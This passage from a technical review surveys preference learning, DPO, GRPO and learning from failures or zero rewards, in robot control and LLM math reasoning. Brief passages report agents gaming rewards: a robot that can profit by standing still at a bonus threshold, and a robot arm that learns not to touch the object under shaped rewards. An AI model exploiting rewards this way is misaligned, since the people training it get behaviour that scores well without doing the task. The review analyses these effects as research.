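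*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) computes a potential from the similarity between a camera image and a written goal, without any preference comparisons. It adds a bonus that grows as the potential nears a completion threshold. With the default settings, a robot that stands still at the threshold receives 0.25 from the bonus on every step, so it may gain by staying there. Robots trained with this method learned faster and succeeded more often than robots trained on hand-designed dense rewards alone. Since the baseline already had dense rewards, the result does not show how well the method works when rewards are sparse.

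### Treating a failure as a success at something else

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used failed attempts for training without a judge or a progress score. Their policy takes a goal as part of its input. If it tries to push a box to one place and the box ends up in another, the method stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the box's final position as the goal. The second copy counts as a success, and the policy learns from it how to reach that position.

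The first test of relabelling used a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, which the policy had to match to a target row by flipping one bit at a time. The only feedback was whether the rows matched. A standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible arrangements. With relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ arrangements.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the standard algorithm solved none of these tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced only some progress on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. The best version took its goals from positions the object reached later in the attempt, instead of only the final position. Half of the training attempts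 for lifting began with the box already in the gripper, which made that task easier to learn.

Relabelling also worked better than rewarding the arm for bringing the object closer to its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards, with and without relabelling, and the arm learned none of the tasks. In some runs it learned not to touch the object, because pushing it the wrong way reduced the reward. These rewards replaced the success signal instead of adding to it, so the shaping theorem does not apply to them.

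Hindsight replay works only if the outcome of an attempt can be treated as a goal someone might have set. This is easy when the outcome is the position of a box, but what a faulty computer program does is usually not something anyone would ask for. The method also requires an algorithm that can learn from stored attempts. A preference pair needs only a judge who can tell which of two failures was better, not an alternative goal.

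### Reward models against direct training

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested whether comparisons work better when used directly or through a reward model, giving both methods the same comparisons. The direct method trains the policy from comparisons with a critic, a network that predicts how well an attempt will go. The other method fits a reward model and then runs proximal policy optimization (PPO). The table gives the final reward averaged over ten runs, where higher is better.

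| Task | Direct training with critic | Reward model and PPO | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −86 | −208 | 80% |

The two approaches were comparable by the researchers' preset criteria, though the reward model did significantly worse on LunarLander. It explained only about 70% of the comparisons there, which fits Shi and colleagues' theoretical result that direct training has the advantage when the reward model can't represent the true reward.

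Direct training can also work with very few attempts. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) started with policies that already played Minecraft and used DPO to adjust only the internal representation of the goal, with around 100 attempts per task. The average relative improvement over 17 tasks was 72% for one policy and 82% for another. In a comparison on four tasks, imitating only the best attempts made the policy worse on three, while DPO improved all four, so the rejected attempts evidently helped. On one task, the score was 42.0 before training, 18.2 after imitation and 57.2 after DPO. However, Zhao and colleagues left out every task on which the policy never succeeded.

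### Are the rewards in these tests really sparse?

Most recent tests of preference learning in control use a simulated judge that adds up the true reward over each clip. If that reward is dense, the judge's answers contain dense information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that its main experiments work this way, whereas real robot data often record only whether a whole attempt succeeded or failed. It also reports favourable results using only success-or-failure labels.

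When rewards are sparse, a judge that adds up the reward over each clip has little basis for choosing between clips. Two clips from early in an attempt both total zero, even if one ends much closer to the goal. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) calls comparisons of such clips meaningless and proposes judging clips by regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. *SP3O* (2026) also considers where a clip ends, since people may prefer the clip that finishes nearer the goal. Both proposals require a judge that can recognize progress, as the people watching Enduro could.

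The compared attempts may also come from a policy already trained on better feedback. In one experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) draws 100,000 comparisons from 500 attempts, so each attempt appears in about 400 comparisons. The researchers saved those attempts while training agents on the task's true preferences or rewards. This is a fair test of whether a learned preference model can replace the true one, but it doesn't address the problem of finding good attempts.

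Even with capable judges, learned rewards perform worse than good dense ones. *PRIMT* (2025), which uses large pretrained models as judges, compared its agents with agents trained on the true dense reward. The dense reward gave the best results on every task, with gaps of 1.9% to 17.3%.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* directly tests a sparse reward in DoorKey, where an agent in a small grid world must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and only the goal earns a reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, the paper's direct methods succeeded in every run but learned no faster than the reward-model approach, or than PPO or GRPO with the ordinary reward. A method that scored whole attempts by how often they won comparisons was 22% slower. The researchers excluded larger grids under a rule fixed in advance, because PPO failed there in some runs. PPO finds the goal often enough to learn on the small grid,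 so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons help when successes are much rarer.

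## Experiments on mathematical reasoning

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can mark any attempt right or wrong with very little compute. Researchers can therefore keep the labels fixed and change one other thing, such as which failures they train on, how recently the attempts were generated, or whether they use DPO or GRPO. So far, the first two have made a clear difference, while DPO and GRPO have given nearly the same results.

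### Cutting a failure off at its first pit

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured the benefit of adding failed solutions to a training set of correct ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, modelled on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, to imitate the solutions. The error rate fell slowly as the number of problems, D, grew, roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH.

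Setlur and colleagues next drew 100 attempts per problem from the trained model and trained on up to four correct ones. This worked about as well as doubling the number of problems. The model's own solutions were probably easier to learn from because they resembled text that the original model was already likely to write. But adding more of these solutions for the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually raised the error rate. A checker that looks only at the final answer also accepts solutions with wrong or irrelevant steps, and training on those solutions reinforces the steps. When the researchers inserted such steps into correct solutions, training on the result made the model worse.

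Failed solutions can help to remove these bad habits, but they did not help when used whole. Standard DPO, which paired a correct solution with a complete failed one, did no better than imitation and largely stopped improving as the number of problems grew. Tuning β did not fully prevent the decline.

The version that worked, per-step DPO, cuts each failed solution off after its "first pit". Setlur and colleagues collected eight failed solutions for each problem. After every step of a failed solution, they had the model finish it several times and estimated the chance that at least one of five completions would reach the right answer. The first pit is the first step at which this chance is lowest. Suppose the chances after the four steps of a failed solution are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. The third step is the pit, so the rejected half of the pair consists of steps one to three. The fourth step is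 left out because it only continues the mistake. The chosen half is a complete correct solution.

Per-step DPO matched the accuracy of imitation trained on eight times as many problems. The gain in accuracy is smaller than that ratio suggests, because imitation improves slowly as problems are added. By the fitted curves, eight times the data cuts the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold ratio also leaves out computation. If each of eight failures has six steps and each step needs five completions, the search for pits takes 240 completions per problem.

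Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO on suitable step-by-step pairs has the same solution as a reinforcement learning method that weights each step by how much it improves the chance of success. The proof assumes that both responses in a pair are identical up to the step being tested. The pairs used to get the eightfold figure don't meet this condition because each compares a truncated failure with a separate solution, so the theorem applies to the method only approximately.

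Correct solutions can have weak steps too. In a further test on MATH, the researchers also cut correct solutions off at the first step that sharply lowered the chance of success and used these fragments as rejected examples. This reduced the error rate at every training set size.

The construction needs a model that succeeds fairly often. If the model has a 50% chance of finishing correctly from a sound step, at least one of five completions succeeds 97% of the time, so pits are easy to identify. If the chance is 1%, at least one of five succeeds only 5% of the time, and most sound steps look just like pits. How the starting model was trained also matters. On a toy task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, per-step pairs quickly reduced the test error of a lightly trained model, but did nothing for a model that had memorized its training examples, because all its steps looked equally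 good.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

Lanchantin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO, varying how often they updated the model that generated the attempts. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on NuminaMath, a large collection of math problems with reference answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct attempts on three tests: Math500 (500 problems from MATH), held-out NuminaMath problems, and AMC23, a small set of competition problems.

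| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, training DPO on fresh attempts instead of old ones raised its score by 5.0 points, while replacing online DPO with GRPO changed the score by only 0.6. The standard errors on that test are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the 0.6-point difference could easily be chance. These errors cover only the variation between repeated answers from one trained model, and scores might vary more between training runs. Offline DPO still scored 6.3 points above the starting model, so pairs from old attempts were useful, but less so than pairs from fresh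 ones.

This is a better result for whole-solution pairs than Setlur and colleagues obtained. One possible reason is that Lanchantin and colleagues took both solutions in each pair from the same model, whereas many of the correct solutions in the earlier study came from GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini. When the two solutions come from different models, the learner can often tell them apart by style without learning any mathematics.

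Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update, so machines can generate attempts in parallel while training continues. This also suggests that pairs can come from a fairly recent policy rather than exactly the current one.

Neither method could learn from problems on which the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. In the runs that mixed mathematics with other requests, this removed about half of the mathematics problems from each batch.

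On open-ended requests, where a reward model scored the answers, training on fresh answers again mattered more than the choice of loss. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO won 38.3% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, online DPO 60.1% and GRPO 55.0%. But on the Arena-Hard benchmark, GRPO beat online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4.

Online training with either DPO or GRPO also made the model's choice of next word much more predictable on mathematics, which usually means less varied attempts. Adding a reward for unpredictability did not reliably prevent this. In online DPO, answers could also become extremely short when the reference policy stayed fixed instead of following the learner, and accuracy fell as they shortened.

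### Groups of two

If GRPO gets its signal from comparing successes with failures, it may not need large groups. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the smallest possible group, two attempts per problem, which makes GRPO close to online DPO with one pair per problem.

The experiments involved training three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and testing them on five sets of mathematics problems. Training with groups of two attempts kept 98.1% of the average score reached with groups of 16, using an eighth of the attempts and 21% of the training time. That percentage overstates how well groups of two worked, because the scores also reflect what the models could do before training. Over the five training runs, groups of two produced about 94% of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy that groups of 16 did. For DS-1.5B, the model that started out strongest, the figure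 was 85%.

Small groups make the estimate for each problem noisier. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. But Wu and colleagues argue that the noise in an update depends mainly on the total number of attempts in the batch. A developer who halves the group size can keep that total the same by doubling the number of problems in each batch.

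The effect on hard problems is less clear. Wu and colleagues point out that eight groups of two are as likely to contain a success as one group of 16, or more likely if the policy improves between groups. But this comparison requires equal numbers of attempts, and in the main experiment groups of two had only an eighth as many. On each pass through the problems, a problem the policy solves 1% of the time would have given a usable pair 2% of the time with a group of two, against 15% with a group of 16.

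Groups of two also give hard problems less weight. Wu and colleagues show that, averaged over many pairs, an attempt with reward r gets an advantage of

r − p

whereas in a large group it gets (r − p) / √(p(1−p)). The division doubles the advantage at p = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at p = 0.01. Going from large groups to pairs therefore cuts the weight of the 1% problem to a fifth of what it was, relative to the even one. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dropping the same division slowed learning on the hardest problems.

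Drawing replacement pairs when both attempts get the same result can recover some of the loss. In a longer run on MATH, groups of two with this resampling scored higher than groups of 16 and took less time. Wu and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which is reasonable when successes are common. At a success rate of 0.5, it takes four attempts on average to get one usable pair, but at 0.01 it takes about 101. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes varying the number of attempts with the difficulty of the problem. In its example, one problem yields its first success on the second attempt and another on the tenth. With a fixed group of eight, some attempts on the first problem are wasted, and the second problem provides no learning signal.

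### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight attempts per problem. They trained one version only to make correct attempts more likely, and another only to make wrong attempts less likely. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. The last row is for a version that learned from both kinds of attempt, with correct ones given a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

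| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Failures, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and beat it when the model had many attempts. Training on successes alone also raised single-attempt accuracy, but with 256 attempts the model solved fewer problems than it had before training, because its output had narrowed too much toward the solutions it happened to find early. This pattern is much firmer on MATH than on AIME, where the figures need some caution because the competition has only 30 problems and the difference between 46.7% and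 53.3% is two problems.

A model can improve without ever being shown a success, because penalising a wrong word shifts probability mostly to the alternatives that were already likely. Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to a wrong next word, 0.3 to the right one and 0.1 to another wrong one. If it picks the first and fails, the update changes the three words' underlying scores in the proportions −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, so the right word gains most. If the right word had started with a probability of 0.001, its figure would have been only +0.0006. The method therefore depends on coverage, as Zhu and colleagues recognise when they say that it refines existing knowledge and doesn't introduce new behaviour.

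A second experiment shows this dependence clearly. Qwen3-4B can answer either directly or after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode, and training on failures alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored in its reasoning mode without any of this training. The model already had the ability, but training on successes alone failed to bring it out.

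With fresh attempts, training on failures alone produces the same average update as training on successes alone, because making failure less likely makes success more likely. The differences in the table must come from randomness in the sampled attempts and from practical details, such as making several updates on each batch.

That randomness depends strongly on the success rate. If the score vectors of successes and failures are about equally long, the variance of each method's update is roughly proportional to the share of attempts it uses. At a success rate of 63%, failures are the minority, so learning from them gives the less noisy estimate. At 1%, learning from failures alone has about 100 times the variance of learning from successes alone. The results of Zhu and colleagues are therefore good evidence that failures matter when a model is already fairly capable, but weak evidence about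 what happens when success is rare. Learning from failures would still change the policy after a batch in which every attempt fails, unlike GRPO, but the change would be almost all noise.

### Near misses and obvious mistakes

A wrong solution usually contains a good deal of sound work. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) shows this by training models to imitate wrong solutions. After Qwen2.5-3B learned to reproduce solutions to general reasoning questions that ended in a wrong answer, its average on four mathematics tests rose from 32.2% to 38.4%. Imitating correct solutions raised it only to 35.4%. Most of that three-point gap comes from four extra problems solved on the AMC test, and without that test the averages are 37.8% for wrong solutions and 37.2% for correct ones. Imitating wrong solutions was still no worse than imitating correct ones. Standard DPO lowers the probability of a whole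 failed solution, so it must also lower the probability of many steps that the model needs.

A failure that closely resembles a success should do less of this damage, because the shared steps cancel. Wu and colleagues' analysis gives a further reason to prefer such failures. If the score vectors of the two attempts each have variance V and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

2V × (1 − ρ)

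When a success and a failure are unrelated, subtracting the failure gives an update with twice the variance of the success alone. Subtraction reduces the noise only when the correlation between the two is above one half, as it is when the failure is a near miss.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested the idea on multiple-choice questions. They trained one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong answers, then chose the option with the highest ratio of the first copy's probability to the second's. On a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training, 66% after training on right answers and 81% with the second copy added. When they varied the wrong answers used in training, wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by wrong answers to other science questions and then sentences from an unrelated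 test, although even these brought the score to about 70%. The experiment cleanly compares near misses with irrelevant failures, but only for choosing between given answers, and the combined model cannot easily write solutions of its own. The near misses are also exactly the kind of wrong option that the model has to reject in the test.

Experiments on written solutions give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) used a verifier to select the failures that were hardest to recognise. On GSM8K, DPO with these failures beat DPO with random ones by about two points in three model families, averaged over several training runs. DPO with the hard failures also beat the starting models by 2.3 to 3.8 points. On MATH, DPO with random failures sometimes made the model slightly worse.

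Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce convincing mistakes. It earned the most reward for a well-formatted solution with a wrong final answer, plus bonuses if a reward model and a judge rated the reasoning as sound. Di and colleagues then ran DPO on three models that had already been trained with GRPO, pairing each model's own correct solutions with these wrong ones. For comparison, they also ran DPO with ordinary wrong solutions drawn by sampling. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests.

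| Model | After GRPO | Then DPO with ordinary failures | Then DPO with plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.8 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.1 | 18.5 | 19.6 |

(The paper's own averages also cover two tests outside mathematics, and are too low because they divide seven scores by eight.)

Pairs built from ordinary failures lowered the average for every model, and pairs built from plausible failures raised it by half a point or less. Gains that small could be chance, so the table is stronger evidence that poor pairs do harm than that good ones help. The ordinary failures mostly contained faulty logic, whereas the plausible ones tended to apply a false fact or theorem inside otherwise coherent reasoning.

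*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that the usual way of finding preference pairs for hard problems produces poor ones. A developer draws perhaps 16 attempts and pairs the best with a random loser. The two often have so little in common that the model can separate them by superficial features. The paper recommends pairs that lie close to the boundary between right and wrong, although very similar pairs are the most prone to likelihood displacement. When successes are rare, a developer may not find a close match for any of them.

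### More pairs per problem

Most of these experiments used one pair per problem and discarded the other attempts. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared this with several losses that use the whole group of attempts. One of them averages the DPO loss over every pair of a good and a bad response. Another compares the average implicit reward of the good responses with that of the bad ones. In the online runs, Qwen3-4B attempted problems from a set of 17,000, and a checker marked each attempt right or wrong. In the offline runs, several models wrote the responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst of them.

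Using the whole group worked better than using a single pair in both settings. Leng and colleagues also ran the group losses with and without a term that rewards the likelihood of the good responses. They found the term critical both for the final score and for preventing training from collapsing.

Lanchantin and colleagues had tried both averaging over all the pairs and adding GRPO's loss to DPO's in their online runs, and neither made a substantial difference. A likelihood term didn't help either. They explain that the chosen solutions had not lost much probability, so the term had little to correct. That may explain why Leng and colleagues got a different result, but they also used different models and divided each log-ratio by the length of the response. A developer can tell whether a particular run needs the term by watching whether the chosen attempts become less likely.

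The benefit of whole groups may also be smaller when successes are rare. Leng and colleagues' offline groups for the smaller models had eight good and eight bad responses, which give 64 overlapping pairs, equivalent to about eight independent pairs. A group with one success and 15 failures gives 15 pairs, equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Part of the reported gain may come simply from training on 16 responses per problem instead of two.

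### How rare were the successes?

None of these experiments directly tested learning when success is rare. The starting model in Lanchantin and colleagues' study solved 47% of Math500, and Zhu and colleagues' main model solved 63% of MATH. In the study by Setlur and colleagues, stronger models supplied a correct solution to every problem, so any failed attempt could be paired with a correct one, however rarely the learner succeeded. A red-team attacker, or any other learner, has no such source of correct solutions when the task is unsolved.

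Most of the models were also small, and many came from the Qwen family. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models when they tested training on failures alone, and they recommend their mixture of successes and failures for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B also gained from online pairs, so the benefit of pairs isn't confined to one family. There is less evidence that a weaker model could learn from failures alone.

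On harder problems, a larger share of the solutions that pass even a good checker are faulty. Suppose that 1% of faulty solutions reach the right answer by luck. If the model solves a problem soundly in 10% of attempts, about 92% of the solutions that pass are sound. If it does so in 1% of attempts, only about half are. *Mining or Synthesis?* derives the related result that drawing more attempts with an imperfect checker raises the share of false successes among the newly added examples. The chosen solution in a preference pair is then often faulty, like the rejected one, and DPO trains the policy towards it.

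Preference pairs also seem to improve the reliability of existing abilities more often than they add new ones. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared DPO with imitation on logical reasoning that a program can check formally. With a 4-billion-parameter model, both methods solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. DPO solved 25 that imitation missed, and imitation solved eight that DPO missed. DPO more clearly improved how consistently the model solved a problem and how often its reasoning passed the check. That consistency is valuable for a learner that already succeeds occasionally, but so few additional solved problems are little help to one that never succeeds.

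## Experiments where no attempt succeeds

When every attempt at a problem fails, success labels don't distinguish one attempt from another, so GRPO gets no learning signal from the group and DPO has no preference pair to train on. Verma's book describes an early run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

When no attempt succeeds, a developer can change the attempts, for example by adding easier problems or hints, or change the scoring, for example by giving partial credit to the better failures. Preference labels are a form of scoring. They can rank two failed attempts if the judge can tell them apart, but labelling the pair does not produce a successful attempt.

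### Four methods that stayed at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* with a puzzle about star graphs, which have several branches running out from a centre. The model reads a list of connections between numbered nodes and must write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Only a completely correct path earns a reward. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches and each path has ten nodes.

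The puzzle requires no outside knowledge, and it is easy to solve by working back from the destination, because each node on a branch leads to only one new node until the centre. A model that reliably followed a randomly chosen branch to its end would succeed one time in ten, but the model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with four methods. Dr. GRPO used only the final reward. VinePPO, a method for credit assignment, scored each step by how much it changed the policy's chance of success. Progress rewards scored each step by how much it changed a separate helper model's chance of success. Best-of-N fine-tuning rewarded the model for getting at least one success in eight attempts, which should encourage variety.

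All four stayed at a success rate of zero. VinePPO and progress rewards took about five times as long per iteration, so Prakash and Buvanesh also trained them for about five times as long, with no effect. They had to write their own versions of several methods, and these could have contained mistakes. But all four methods learned to solve small graphs with three branches and three-node paths, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO needed fewer iterations there than Dr. GRPO, as earlier work had found.

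Best-of-N fine-tuning also failed on graphs with five branches and five-node paths, which Dr. GRPO could solve. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the failure to the large negative updates the method makes when nearly every attempt fails. These updates made the model repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

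### Why the step rewards were zero too

VinePPO and progress rewards both calculate

step reward = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

where V is the estimated chance of success from that point. In these experiments, a model finished the attempt three times from each point, and V was the share of correct results. If every completion fails, V is zero before and after every step, so a correct move along the right branch earns the same zero as nonsense. The method gives a reward at every step, but all the rewards depend on somebody finishing the task. Per-step DPO estimates its chances in the same way and would have the same problem here.

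Progress rewards can avoid this by using a more capable helper model to finish the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh trained one helper on graphs with five branches and five-node paths, and it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. They trained a second on both these and the hard graphs, and it solved about 85%. About 50% of the step rewards were nonzero with the first helper, and about 60% with the second. The policy still never solved a hard graph, and its output often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

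Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers were too different from the policy. A helper may be able to finish from a position where the policy can't, so a step that improves the helper's chances may not improve the policy's. The formula suggests another problem, because the step rewards of an attempt add up to V at the end minus V at the start, as with potential-based shaping rewards. V is zero at the end of a failed attempt, and it was high at the start because the helpers could solve most of the graphs. The step rewards of every failed attempt therefore added up to a negative number, and the training objective multiplied them by five. With no successes to reinforce, most of this signal would have pushed the policy away from its own output without pushing it toward a better one.

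### Which easier graphs helped

Adding easier graphs solved the problem without any change to Dr. GRPO. When half the training set consisted of graphs with five branches and five-node paths, the model learned to solve the hard graphs as well. The 65% helper shows how this can happen, since practice on medium graphs was enough for it to solve most of the hard ones without ever training on them. Once such practice produces some successes on the hard graphs, the model can improve further on them from ordinary rewards.

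Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches and five-node paths, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which is not enough when there are ten. With five branches and two-node paths, it learned to look up the destination in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. A developer who watched only the average reward might have mistaken this for progress on the hard task.

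It is hard to know in advance which easy problems teach the right skill, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model on an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph, and the training reward rose to 1.0. They recommend including every available level of difficulty. The mixture worked for one small model on one artificial task, and the model still needed some initial success on the easier graphs.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a very simple transformer in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model sees two separate chains of nodes and a starting node, and must find the end of the chain that contains it. If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns in polynomial time to follow the chain step by step, which also works on longer examples. If almost none do, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially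 many training steps. Success is common in this task, since an attempt stops at the end of either chain and random wandering should be right about half the time. The difficulty with long examples is credit assignment, so easier examples can help with assigning credit as well as with finding a success.

### Hints that developers later remove

A hint makes the original problem easier, so the developer doesn't need to find a suitable easier one. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The model learned from its own continuations and never had to reproduce the human text. The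 table shows the percentage of hard problems it solved without hints after training.

| Training problems | Hints during training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Hard only | No | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Hard only | Yes | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Hard and 256 easier | No | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| Hard and 256 easier | Yes | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easier | No | 2.2 | 25.1 |
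| Hard and about 1,000 easier | Yes | 14.0 | 36.4 |

The starting model could occasionally solve these problems. It succeeded on 0.6% of attempts in the new test, and a problem with that success rate has nearly an even chance of showing no success in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on the hard problems alone raised the success rate to 13.6%, so it was slow but clearly useful. Adding hints raised the rate by about two more percentage points with one attempt per problem and nearly ten with 16.

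Hints mattered much more when the training set also contained easier problems. Without hints, adding those problems did harm, which seems to contradict the star-graph result. Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to ray interference, in which training improves performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the others, because the problems share parameters. In a small experiment that paired a hard problem with an easy one, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, and a closely related one interfered less. The medium star graphs required the same procedure as the hard ones, whereas two competition problems may have little in common.

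Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps a model even when the hint is removed, because a model working from a hint often goes back over earlier steps and so passes through positions it could also reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

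After being trained to imitate the full human solutions, the model solved only 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt, and its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human solutions and the model's own way of reasoning. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) tries to reduce that difference by interleaving expert solutions with the model's own reasoning before reinforcement learning starts.

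In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liao, Dong and colleagues had the model write its own hints by condensing a reference solution into a plan, without the full working. Their method, SAGE, gives a hint only if every attempt in a group fails, and makes the hint more detailed if the next group fails too. A hint that gives away the answer is too strong, because every attempt then succeeds and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. A group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when each attempt has a one-half probability of success.

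The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests, taken without hints, and the share of training problems that the model never solved during training. For SAGE, a problem solved with a hint counts as solved.

| Model | Score before training | Score after GRPO | Score after SAGE | Never solved, GRPO | Never solved, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 40.2% | 30.0% |
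| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The weakest model gained most, which makes sense because it had the most unsolved problems. Even with hints, it never solved 30% of them. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO and gained 1.2 points. A version that adjusts the hints once per pass through the data took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and gained 0.8 points.

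### Curricula for problems out of reach

A curriculum chooses training problems by difficulty and changes the choice as the model improves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed for its first success. They allowed up to 256 attempts with each of three random seeds, or up to 768 per problem. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it had rarely solved and ten that it had not solved. Next, they ran GRPO on a range of problems that included unsolved ones and enough solvable ones to provide rewards. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

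They tested five models on 560 problems each. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350. The models could now solve 226 of the original 538, but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but the net fall of 188 is less affected because chance gains and losses partly cancel out.

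The comparison does not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the choice of problems, so the curriculum may explain only part of the improvement. The curriculum also didn't always improve single-attempt accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 34.4% on Math500 with the curriculum and 46.2% with ordinary GRPO.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model failed in all of 64 attempts and rewrites them with easier answer formats, such as multiple choice. Training with GRPO directly on the original problems gave little or no improvement, but gains from the easier formats carried over to the originals. A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, however, so some of the reasoning that earns a reward will be wrong.

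A curriculum can also be too hard. In *Question Begets Question* (2026), a model practised on new problems generated from ones it had already attempted 16 times. It kept improving until the end of training when it had solved the original problems 8 to 15 times, but its performance peaked midway and then declined when it had solved them only 1 to 7 times.

### Feedback from a trained critic

Written feedback can help a policy succeed after its first attempt fails. In Singh and colleagues' MBPP run, the policy earned no reward for about 600 steps. To try to shorten that wait, they added a critic, a second model that comments on the first attempt. The policy then writes a revised answer, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is correct. Training therefore favours comments that help this particular policy, which an accurate comment may not do. With the trained critic, the policy reached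 high accuracy on the same exercises within 400 steps.

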